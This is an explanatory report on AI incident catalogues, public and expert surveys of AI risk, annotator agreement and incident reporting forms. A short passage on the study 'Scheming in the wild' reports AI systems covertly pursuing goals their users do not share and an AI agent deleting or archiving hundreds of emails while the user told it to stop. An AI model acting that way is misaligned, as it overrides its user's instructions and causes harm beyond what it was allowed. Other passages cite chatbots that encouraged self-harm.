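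About 8,500 posts expressed grief at losing an AI companion. Their number jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent in any expert list they reviewed. However, they compared categories, not the roughly 1,700 individual risks in MIT's repository, so some of these harms may appear there under a broader heading. Even so, their study gives better evidence than the model-card study does that people outside labs notice different things.

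*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) has a narrower scope. It covers scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers do not share, and related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. The team searched X (formerly Twitter) for screenshots and shared transcripts of such behaviour. They collected nearly 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 and used software to narrow these down to 698 separate incidents. In one, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop.

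The AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of the 698 incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues put this down to journalists' preference for stories with a human angle and a measurable harm. The database's rules must explain some of it too, since they require a harm or a near miss, and most of the damage reported on X was slight or easy to undo. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also accept that many of the cases could be ordinary malfunctions. Of the 698, 516 received the lowest score that counted as clear evidence.

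Posts bypass two of the six filters, disclosure and capture, but not the earlier ones. A woman who doesn't know that software rejected her won't complain about it on Reddit. If she did suspect it, a complaint in a jobs forum might be enough to put her case in the Google team's dataset, which has a subcategory for automated hiring. Many posts in that subcategory are about one-way video interviews with AI software and the lack of provision for disabled applicants.

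Using social media posts instead of news reports replaces journalists' biases with new ones. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Technology professionals and AI enthusiasts are overrepresented on X, and they are more likely to post about a coding assistant than about a benefits decision. More than 70 per cent of the Reddit posts described harm to the person posting, which helps to explain why so few dealt with pollution or monopoly.

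Reports can also be inaccurate, since users can doctor a screenshot, exaggerate, or mistake a simple error for deceit. In a hand check of the Reddit data, 30 per cent of the posts that the model had flagged did not describe an AI harm as the team defined it. If that rate held, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts would not meet the definition, though later sorting was meant to remove some of them. The largest category, at 45 per cent of posts, was user frustration, much of it about routine nuisances.

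The posters can hardly be called contributors either, since they did not know they were helping to write a list of harms and cannot object to a label or propose a better one. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that a public post does not amount to consent, and they release paraphrased summaries in place of the originals. Still, a team made up largely of a lab's employees chose the method, and the categories came from the lab's own model. The list includes plenty that is awkward for AI companies, so there is no sign of censorship, but the power to define the categories stayed with the lab.

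### Why the number of entries means so little

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is by far the largest of the event catalogues. By October 2026 it had more than 17,000 entries, while the AI Incident Database had about 1,600 incidents. The monitor is larger partly because it also counts hazards, which made up 5,312 of its 14,530 entries when Mengesha and colleagues checked it earlier that year.

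The rest is mostly due to automation. The monitor receives batches of articles that a news-tracking service has grouped by event, and a language model labels each batch as an incident, a hazard or irrelevant. The system processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it can count later coverage as a new event. If one newspaper reports on a Monday that applicants are suing over the CV tool, and another covers the lawsuit the following Monday, the monitor may well list two incidents. It also includes general articles about trends, which describe no particular event.

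Mengesha and colleagues also searched the monitor for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, and three cases were left after they removed duplicates and general articles.

A single entry in the AI Incident Database can cover tens of thousands of cases, while an entry in another catalogue may cover only a twenty-fifth of one. Of the 12 AI Incident Database entries that stood for at least 10,014 conversations, six described individual people, three described safety tests and three were broad accounts of many users.

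Trends in the number of entries can be just as misleading. Between 2024 and 2025, matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in the monitor. A reader who saw only these figures could conclude that chatbots had become far more dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues also estimated the underlying totals, using surveys, web traffic and statistics published by OpenAI. They estimated that Americans sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and about 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in roughly 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses therefore grew by two-thirds, while their share of conversations fell from 60 per cent to about a third.

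The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and Mengesha and colleagues give it only medium confidence. It is still much more informative than the entry counts. It was possible only because OpenAI chose to release the figures, so labs also have a different kind of influence over what outsiders can find out, through their choice of which data to release.

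Researchers who combine catalogues need to be careful for the same reasons. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, assembled 9,705 entries to study how organisations respond to failures. The OECD's monitor supplied 7,027 of them, AIAAIC 1,478 and the AI Incident Database 1,200. Any percentage for the whole set would therefore mostly describe the monitor's entries, including its duplicates. Sensibly, they also give results for each source. Even within one database, it is easy to confuse reports with incidents. The AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports in March 2026 but only 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

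### What the law sends to authorities

Only the companies that run the systems could provide better numbers, and fear of lawsuits discourages them from doing so voluntarily. A few laws now require some of them to report, but mostly to officials rather than the public.

The broadest reporting law is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to compile or publish these reports. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

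Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, object that the Act's definition of a serious incident sets too high a bar for many telecommunications failures. The definition, which they quote, covers death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If a phone network's AI slowly degraded the service, or gave some customers a worse connection than others, the failure might never qualify.

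The captain's case could fit this definition better than it fits most catalogues' rules. Sex discrimination in hiring may well breach a law that protects fundamental rights, so a European employer that discovered the tool's penalty on the word "women's" might have to report it to an official. The captain and other employers that use the tool might still not find out.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, are much narrower. They apply to a handful of developers of the most advanced models and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither requires public disclosure of incident reports. The CV tool would fall outside both laws because its maker is not one of those developers and the tool does not cause those kinds of harm.

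As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that specifically required reports of AI incidents. India, the world's most populous country, has laws on reporting cyberattacks and data breaches. But Agarwal, who works in India's telecommunications department, and Nene found no rule requiring a phone company to report a biased or malfunctioning algorithm. They recommend adding AI failures to the existing telecoms rules, which would probably be quicker than waiting for a general AI law. So the people least likely to appear in a catalogue based on English-language news also tend to live where companies don't have to report AI incidents.

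Reports to authorities could contain information that public entries lack. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that finding the cause of a failure requires logs of what the system did, documentation of how it was built, and details of the other software it used. Public databases rarely have this information, because it is sensitive and nobody has to disclose it. They want developers to keep such records and give them to investigators on request. An authority could then publish the cause of a failure without the private data behind it, though none of the three laws requires it to do so.

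The federal bill H.R. 9333 would change little at first, because only willing companies would report under its voluntary measures.

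## Studies that ask the public and experts which risks matter

A harm usually enters a catalogue because somebody reported it, and most people never report anything. Researchers can ask those people what worries them about AI. In such studies, the public has mostly named hazards that experts already list, but has weighted them very differently than experts do.

### A public vote on AI risks

The Collective Intelligence Project, a grant-funded American non-profit, recruited 1,000 Americans for *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) over two weeks in June 2023. The sample matched the national population by age, gender, income and region. OpenAI cooperated in the exercise and agreed in advance to consider the results, respond to them and meet some of the participants.

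The participants used a wiki-survey, an online poll to which voters can add options. Each voter saw two statements at a time about what would make AI safe for the public and picked one. The software ranked the statements by how often they won. The organisers wrote the first 92 statements, and participants added 44 that passed moderation. The top five all came from participants, which gives some support for letting people write their own entries. However, the fourth-place statement, that AI should help people and not hurt them, is so general that few voters would oppose it and engineers could not test it.

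The winning statement asked that people fully understand AI models, and added that "Over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". The organisers treated over-reliance as a main finding and recommended that companies develop tests for it. Six participants discussed it with OpenAI. One compared ChatGPT to satellite navigation, which has stopped people memorising routes, and said she saw herself "falling into that same trap".

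The evidence for this finding is thin. A voter could have chosen the winning statement for its first half alone. The organisers also sorted all 136 statements into 15 categories, and the category about effects on people's thinking came 12th. They chose the six people who met OpenAI from among the first volunteers to respond, so this group was in effect recruited by open call, though from within a representative sample.

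The vote on regulation was clearer. A demand for sufficient regulation came second, and a call to scrap the rules and let AI "run wild" came last. But a proposal to regulate AI models like nuclear weapons also did poorly, finishing third from bottom. The top three categories were oversight, public understanding and governance, which all ranked above any particular danger. The highest-ranked danger was misuse, such as spreading misinformation or enabling violence.

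A list of hazards has little room for answers about who should be in charge, but the question asked people what they wanted to "make sure" of, which invites answers about safeguards. Some of the organisers' own statements were also about who should measure and reduce risks. Moderation further limited what people could vote for. The organisers removed statements that they thought nobody could act on, and gave as an example the view that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI" at all.

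OpenAI sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, but the Collective Intelligence Project does not explain how they fitted into a sample meant to match the population. In its published reply, OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation and noted that it had already discussed the risk in a document about GPT-4. It also pointed to other programmes, including grants to ten teams working on public input, but it named no new test and set no date for one. Over-reliance is not a main category in OpenAI's 2025 framework for catastrophic risks. The company had promised only to listen and reply, so the exercise is open to the objection that consultation that gives participants no power mainly helps whoever runs it.

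### Harms in the public's own words

A vote shows how people rank statements, but it is weaker evidence of what they would write unprompted. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 Americans to describe harms in their own words. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and aimed for equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age groups.

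Each participant thought of uses for an AI system much like today's chatbots and for a stronger one five to ten years away. They chose the use they expected AI to change most, then described the harm that could follow if someone misused the system or if it worked badly. For misuse, 35 per cent of answers mentioned social or psychological harm, with manipulation, misinformation and damage to mental health each in about one answer in eight. For failures, participants most often wrote about economic harm (34 per cent) and physical harm (30 per cent).

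Mun and colleagues compared these answers with an expert list from 2023 and found that participants had raised some risks missing from it, including distrust of AI and of institutions. One participant expected people to lose trust in medical professionals. Each kind of distrust appeared in only 5 or 6 per cent of answers. Another expert list, MIT's list of 24 kinds of risk, now mentions mistrust as a result of AI systems that nobody can explain.

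Participants also described what people would lose if a use of AI were never developed, which hazard catalogues leave out by design. One wrote that immigrants would go without easy translation. The size of the loss people expected predicted their support for a use better than the amount of harm they expected from it.

People can say more in a story than in a survey box. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked residents of the European Union to write stories of about 300 words, set five years in the future, in which generative AI harms the news. They analysed 119 stories: 35 by news consumers, 41 by content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 43 by people who worked in information technology.

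All three groups wrote about lost jobs, misinformation and a more divided society. News consumers wrote most about personal well-being, including addiction and the effects of online harassment. Content creators gave the richest account of how journalism could get worse, and it was mostly technology workers who brought up hacking. In some stories, journalists knew that an AI tool was unreliable but used it anyway because they feared for their jobs. Kieslich and colleagues point out that earlier expert assessments concentrated on consumers and society and missed such dilemmas among media workers.

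The three groups did nearly the same task, so this is fairly direct evidence that a list's contents depend on who writes it. But the tasks differed in the required main character, which was a news consumer for news consumers, a content creator for content creators, and a developer for technology workers. Some of the contrast between the groups may come from this one difference rather than from what the writers knew.

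In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) then asked Americans for stories about personal chatbots, and this time the stories could be hopeful. Of the 106 stories they analysed, 47 described benefits to individuals but only five described benefits to society. Forty described harm to individuals and 26 described harm to society. Many writers feared that people would lose skills, creativity and contact with one another.

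A few of the fictional stories from about a hundred participants came close to the rejected chess captain's case. In some, staff used chatbots to screen job applicants, and one participant objected that "someone can't be defined by their resume". Another participant worried that chatbots would lead people to abandon religion, which none of MIT's 24 categories mentions.

Kieslich and colleagues argue that fears about what technology turns people into go beyond earlier assessments, which mostly dealt with measurable risks. MIT's list covers some of these fears, with entries on over-reliance and on loss of human agency, which includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled". But researchers and developers give such harms little space in their own lists, so the public's contribution was mostly to emphasize them more.

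By contrast, none of the 119 stories about news mentioned environmental costs, and fewer than 2 per cent of the answers that Mun and colleagues collected did. The tasks probably explain some of this. Someone asked to say how AI will affect individuals, or to write a story with characters and a plot, is likely to think of people before data centres.

It is also getting harder to be sure that the public wrote the answers. For the chatbot study, the researchers told participants not to use AI, blocked pasting and ran the stories through a detector. They contacted 16 people whose stories it had flagged, and 14 withdrew. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) instead has a language model write a story about a given type of harm in the news, then rewrite it as if a new law were in force, such as a duty on publishers to provide tools that identify AI-generated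 articles. This could help compare policies, but somebody has to choose the type of harm first, so the stories cannot show which harms the public would have named.

### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method. In this method, panel members answer separately and anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see how the others answered and why, and can change their own answers. Anonymity stops the views of well-known experts from counting for more than others', and the written reasons can clear up disagreements caused by different readings of a question. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

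The researchers invited people from their own database and asked them to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people they approached in these two ways, 163 took part. The other 109 members presumably came through professional networks or a form on which anyone could volunteer, so this panel was also recruited partly by open call. Members needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The table shows where members worked and lived, as a share of those who answered each question.

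| Employer | Share of 227 | Region | Share of 211 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 45% | North America | 43% |
| Other research organisation | 24% | Europe | 36% |
| Other company | 13% | Asia | 8% |
| Other organisation | 9% | Oceania | 7% |
| Government | 5% | Middle East | 3% |
| Leading AI company | 4% | Elsewhere | 3% |

Only nine panel members said they worked for the companies that build the most advanced models, so those companies could not have dominated the ratings. Only two said they were in Africa. Many panel members are co-authors of the study, and the co-authors include McGregor of the AI Incident Database and employees of IBM Research and Trustible, so the call for experts evidently reached some of the people who already run or sponsor catalogues.

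The experts rated only risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

The risks with the highest average severity were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. Their averages ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their order means little. If organisations added no new safeguards, the average expert estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from 18 of the 24 risks. With affordable safeguards, the estimate was still at least 5 per cent for all 24.

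Saeri and colleagues give reasons to treat these very high numbers with caution. Specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers. The ratings are more useful for comparing risks than for predicting disasters.

Environmental harm, which the public hardly mentioned, was one of five risks that stayed above 10 per cent even with safeguards. However, only 34 panel members claimed expertise in it, the fewest for any risk.

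Over-reliance came 20th for severity, but eighth when all the experts could pick any three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale missed something. The second explanation is plausible because the scale covered ten areas of harm, such as deaths, financial loss and privacy, but not lost skills or loneliness. Many of the public's stories were about these fears, which would have been hard to score on the scale.

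### What a list of 24 risks leaves out

The 24 risks came from MIT's repository, whose structure draws heavily on work by DeepMind researchers, and some of the people who built the repository also ran the expert study. A fixed list ensures that everyone rates the same risks and keeps the survey short enough to finish. But the experts could only rate the risks on the list. If they all thought a 25th risk was the worst, they could mention it in a comment, but it would have no rating.

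Each entry on the list also combines different risks. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone attacker with an ordinary chatbot, so a high score does not show which the experts had in mind. The list included AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer, but the severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems. Experts struggled to rate it, and Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts. Nobody asked a similar panel to name risks without a list, so it is unclear how much the list changed the results.

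One expert asked for another category of people, for someone who "doesn't get hired because of bias" and never uses the AI system, as was the case for the chess captain. The survey's nearest category was "affected stakeholder", which also covers consumers and the general public. The experts rated AI users and affected stakeholders as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and put most of the responsibility on governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. Participants needed experience of working on AI risk, so the harm the captain suffered would not have qualified her to take part.

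### Recruited samples and open calls

Researchers who recruit a sample can make it resemble a population, as the Collective Intelligence Project did, but the organisers of an open call can't control who responds. One editor supplied more than half the reports in the AI Incident Database, whereas each storyteller in the two studies of fiction wrote one story.

A sample that matches the population by age and income may still contain nobody with a particular experience. Suppose biased hiring software has cost one adult in 2,000 an interview (an invented rate). A survey of 1,000 adults would contain half such a person on average, and the chance that it contains none is:

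(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

Three in five such surveys would therefore include no one like the captain. If she did take part and wrote a statement about her case, 999 other people would vote on whether it mattered. Recruited samples are good for measuring how widely people share a concern but poor for finding rare harms. A submission form that stays open is better for that.

The samples also had gaps. Of the 119 people who wrote about news, 106 were white and 84 had a degree. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that online panels miss people with few digital skills, and recommend workshops with vulnerable groups, perhaps through non-profits. People in such workshops might mention benefits less often. In the chatbot study by Kieslich and colleagues, participants who had experienced discrimination at least sometimes were less likely to write about benefits (39 per cent against 51 per cent),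 though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

Free-text answers avoid the limits of a fixed list, but researchers then have to sort them. Three of the *Particip-AI* researchers built categories from 80 responses, and OpenAI's GPT-4 applied them to the rest. On the two main questions about harm, its agreement with the human coders was 0.66 and 0.67, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A lab's model therefore sorted most of the public's complaints about AI, though it used categories the researchers had chosen.

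The participants had no chance to object to the results, whereas the experts in the Delphi study read one another's arguments and could revise their ratings twice. The method does not require expertise, so maintainers who want affected people to have a say over a catalogue's categories could run the same kind of rounds with them.

All these studies stopped collecting answers once the researchers published. Mun et al. and Saeri et al. released their data, which a catalogue's editors could use. In the June 2023 poll, a statement about people becoming too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners ranked in the bottom five of 136. That ranking predates the lawsuits against Character.ai and the Reddit posts mourning lost AI companions, and it has not been updated.

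## Tests of how reliably entries are judged and classified

When a reader sends a catalogue a news story about an AI incident, an editor has to decide whether the story is true, whether the catalogue already has the incident, whether it belongs there, and which category it goes in. Researchers have tested how well people and software sort entries into categories and match reports to known incidents. There is much less evidence on how well they judge whether a report is true or whether it belongs in a catalogue.

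Catalogues, including the AI Incident Database, mostly rely on their sources to be accurate. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the organisation does not independently verify the news reports in its monitor. If a newspaper got the captain's story wrong, both catalogues could repeat the mistake while following their own rules. In the tests below, a label is "accurate" if it matches a human's label for the same text.

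These tests also don't show whether two editors would agree on accepting a submission, because AIAAIC, MIT and the researchers who worked on matching reports all used entries that editors had already accepted. This would be easy to test because the AI Incident Database's queue is public. Two people could each accept or refuse the same hundred submissions and compare their decisions.

### Correcting for luck

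Researchers call the result of such a comparison inter-annotator agreement: how often people who classify the same entry independently choose the same category, corrected for chance. The correction matters when one category is very common. Suppose two people sort 100 incidents into "physical harm" and "other", with these results:

| | Second person: physical | Second person: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
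| First person: physical | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First person: other | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 incidents, which sounds good. But if both had handed out their labels at random, each still using "physical" 80 per cent of the time, they would have agreed on about 68:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

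κ = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair" on a widely used scale, though that label is generous here. Of the 30 incidents that at least one of the two people put under "other", they agreed on only 10. Someone studying discrimination, which would come under "other", would get a rather different set of cases depending on whose labels they used.

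If both people had used each label half the time, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent, and the same 80 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.6. The raw percentage of agreement therefore means little unless readers also know how common each category is.

Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement and works for any number of annotators. Weighted kappa suits scales such as severity because it penalises a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 4 much more than one between 2 and 3. All these scores measure consistency, so two people who make the same mistake every time get a perfect score.

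### Nine rounds at AIAAIC

AIAAIC's working group used alpha to improve its list of harms while drafting it. Abercrombie and colleagues describe nine rounds of tests between February and April 2024, in which members made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. Members picked some incidents from the repository at random and others because they were very different from one another. Each member separately chose harms from drop-down menus that displayed the definitions, and could leave comments. The group built open-source software for the tests that diagrammed everyone's choices for each incident and calculated its alpha. The group used the scores and comments to decide which definitions to reword before the next round.

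Some of the finished definitions distinguish carefully between related categories. "Personal health deterioration" covers individuals, and "damage to public health" covers groups. A harm is "actual" only if the sources explicitly state that it happened, and "potential" if they suggest it is reasonably likely.

The captain's case shows why some disagreement will remain. It could fit "livelihood loss", whose definition mentions reduced employment prospects, as well as "discrimination" and "opportunity loss". If one person picks two of these categories and another picks all three, their agreement falls even though neither has made a clear mistake. Abercrombie and colleagues expected the average alpha to rise towards 1 as the definitions improved, but never to reach it.

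AIAAIC published no alpha values, so outsiders can't check whether agreement rose. Even a rise would be hard to interpret, because the people who tested the definitions had also written them and, after nine rounds of discussion, might agree because they remembered what they meant. A fairer test would give the definitions to people who had never met the group, but AIAAIC had not done this when the paper came out. Still, AIAAIC compared several people's choices, whereas MIT's repository now relies on a single author.

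### Cases that resist a clean entry

Some disagreements come from the events themselves. Paeth and colleagues draw on seven years of work on the AI Incident Database to describe four kinds of case that its editors find difficult.

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty part of the system came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations, as families struggled with severe debts and many children went into foster care. The AI Incident Database treats all this as Incident 101, though one could argue for a separate incident for each family. Disinformation campaigns are also hard to divide into incidents. The editors give a single deepfake its own entry if there is enough reporting on it, as they did with one of Olena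 Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. Otherwise they make one entry for the whole campaign. The number of incidents therefore depends partly on how journalists report a campaign.

Repeated failures could also swamp the catalogue, for example if the CV tool rejected a thousand women for the same reason and each rejection got its own entry. Editors can instead attach an event to a known incident as a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system. This saves a lot of work, but it requires enough detail to tell events apart, and reports on car crashes often group several together with no technical information about each.

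Harm to society as a whole may have no identifiable victim. YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud mainly to people who already doubted the result. No particular viewer was clearly worse off, but the effect on public debate could be serious. The editors accept such cases but admit that they are perhaps the hardest to compare with others.

Finally, some facts cannot be known, possibly including whether the captain would have got an interview without the tool. The database's basic editing rules do not explicitly address such uncertainty, but one of its two main sets of categories does. Annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", quote the passage they relied on and give their reasoning. They could record biased training data as a potential cause of the captain's rejection, then change it to "known" if the vendor later confirmed it.

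The database's other main set of categories came from CSET, whose team repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and questions. This reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it. Paeth and colleagues attribute the remaining variation partly to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. This makes high agreement a less straightforward goal. Five engineers from the same office might agree more often than an engineer, a recruiter and a rejected applicant, but all overlook the same thing. A catalogue that wants varied contributors should probably expect a lower kappa and publish the individual labels alongside the agreed one, so that readers can see who disagreed and about what.

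### Matching a report to a known incident

Whether a report describes a new incident is easier to judge, because it is usually clear whether two articles describe the same event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) presents software built to help the AI Incident Database's editors decide. The software converts the text of each report and each incident into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks the known incidents by how close they are to the new report.

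Russo and colleagues had 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, and held back 475 reports to test software that matches reports to incidents. The correct incident was among the software's top three for 98.2 per cent of the test reports. With titles alone, the figure fell to 77.2 per cent. A standard method based on shared words scored 58.4 per cent, presumably because two newspapers can describe the same event very differently. In another experiment, they added training data in five stages, in date order as it would accumulate in practice, and the top-three figure ranged from 88 to 95 per cent. They describe the improvement as consistent, although the lowest score came at the third stage.

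A list of three likely matches would save an editor with a long queue a lot of searching. But every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the software never had to recognise a new one. It ranks the known incidents even when a report describes something new. If the captain's story is the first about her tool, the top suggestion might be Amazon's old recruiting software, and a hurried editor could file her case there, leaving the catalogue with no separate record of her tool. The opposite error, splitting one event into several, inflates the totals, as happens in the OECD's monitor. To guard against both errors, the software would need a tested cut-off for "none of these". Russo and colleagues also still wanted to try the software in the editors' daily work.

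### Letting language models choose the category

Human annotators had left much of the AI Incident Database unclassified. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that processed the whole database.

The tool uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model in two steps. First, the model summarises the reports on an incident, lists the harms and chooses categories from MIT's repository. It then rates the severity of ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and differential treatment. The second step uses only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original articles had contributed to wrong ratings. The model also writes a short reason for every decision, so that a person can trace mistakes to their source.

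Spot-checks suggested that the tool's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20 per cent of incidents. A few ratings were further off, in some cases because the reports were thin or inconsistent. Ratings were wrong more often for harms that depend on wording, such as unfair treatment, than for those that depend on numbers, such as deaths, which leave less room for interpretation. Mylius advised readers to treat any trends as illustrative. The AI Incident Database now displays the tool's MIT classifications, with a note that software generated them.

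Disagreement with one human reviewer is hard to interpret without knowing how often human reviewers agree with each other. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents, using only the reports in the database. Their weighted kappa was 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, and only 0.31 for the severity of harm. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each rating, and MIT compared the classifications of eight language models with those labels.

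Several models did at least as well as the humans on severity, but four of the eight scored below zero on the EU risk levels, which is worse than chance. MIT had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, read the reasoning behind the ratings and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human score on all five sets of categories.

That result probably overstates the model's accuracy. MIT refined the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the final score, though it plans to keep some incidents separate in future. The model was also compared with labels that both reviewers had corrected together, whereas the human score compares the reviewers' first attempts with each other, so a model exactly as good as one reviewer would probably score higher than the reviewers did. With ten incidents, a single changed label moves the percentage of exact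 matches by ten points.

The experts' low agreement on severity is a bigger obstacle than any weakness in the models, because even a much better model would have no agreed answer to match. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94 per cent of the time, but this consistency doesn't solve the problem, since the model could be repeating an error.

Other researchers already use the ratings as data. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) draws on 44,940 of them, 30 for each of 1,498 incidents. With this many ratings, random errors will average out, but a consistent tendency to underrate a certain kind of harm will not. MIT warns users of the tracker that some labels are likely to differ from expert consensus and advises them to check any trends by other means.

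Using several models helps catch errors only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three language models voted on the category of 6,639 incidents. The study rates its counts for 342 news-style entries from AIAAIC as less dependable than its counts for security flaws. Its categories cover weaknesses in language models, so the models could mark other incidents "out of scope", and the study gives a biased hiring tool as an example. The captain's case would correctly get that label, so anyone who used the counts as a guide to AI harms in general would miss it.

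### What to ask the person reporting

Many errors begin with a report that leaves out information the editor needs. A longer form might fix that, but it would also discourage people from reporting. Longpre and colleagues counted the fields in 12 reporting systems and compared the kinds of information each one covers, such as the system's name, the people affected or the steps to reproduce a fault. The table shows seven of the 12, with the researchers' own FLARE-AI.

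| Form | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for security flaws | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | 11 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| OECD's reporting framework | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| MITRE ATLAS, for attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

The OECD's framework covers slightly more kinds of information than MITRE's form, though it has little more than half as many fields.

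Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. AI developers wanted to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user had accessed the model, for instance through a website or inside another company's product. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. Security researchers, who would fill in the forms, warned that too many required fields would discourage reports.

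FLARE-AI compromises by starting with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone could exploit the flaw maliciously, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear, and only six fields are compulsory. If the person answers yes to the third question, the form stops and directs them to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence could be a crime.

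Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found. After the consultation, the team added definitions of technical terms and an "unknown" option for the model. It also changed "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the original could sound as if the reporter was admitting wrongdoing. These changes are sensible, but the people who asked for them mostly work with AI or computer security. The 32 organisations include no trade union or consumer group, so it is unclear how the form would work for someone like the captain.

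*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* proposes a template that spreads the questions over time. The first report covers what the reporter can reasonably know, such as how the system was being used, what it did, who was harmed and roughly how badly. Follow-up reports with the same identification number add technical detail. Reporters mark dates and numbers as "known", "estimated" or "unknown", so that estimates aren't later mistaken for facts. They describe the system's behaviour without explaining its cause, and record suspected causes using a separate list that includes "unknown".

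The captain could answer much of this, ticking "hiring/recruitment" and "discrimination/bias" and describing her rejection. But her surname and the model's name and version are marked with asterisks, which usually means a field is required, and neither question about the model has an "unknown" box. She could risk giving her surname, but she has no way to find out the version. Adding an "unknown" box to both questions would solve that. According to the paper, little work has been done on helping people with limited technical knowledge to report.

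Required technical fields therefore change who appears in a catalogue. If a form requires the CV tool's version number, an engineer who tests the tool can file a report but the woman it rejected can't. The remaining entries will be tidier and easier to classify, and the catalogue's kappa may well rise, since it measures agreement only on submitted reports. Very short forms cause problems too, including vague entries, duplicates and the floods of machine-written reports that software projects have had to deal with.

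FLARE-AI's results don't yet show where the best balance lies, because Longpre and colleagues left its effect on reporting rates to future research. A catalogue could test this by giving half its visitors a short form and the other half a long one, then counting how many people finish each, how many of the reports an editor can use, and how many come from people outside the industry.

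## Case histories from software security

Software security's main open catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), dates from 1999 and was the model for AVID. Each entry has an identifier, such as CVE-2020-19909. CVE has always accepted reports from outsiders, and AI catalogues are likely to have some of the problems that followed as they grow.

### How a flaw gets its number

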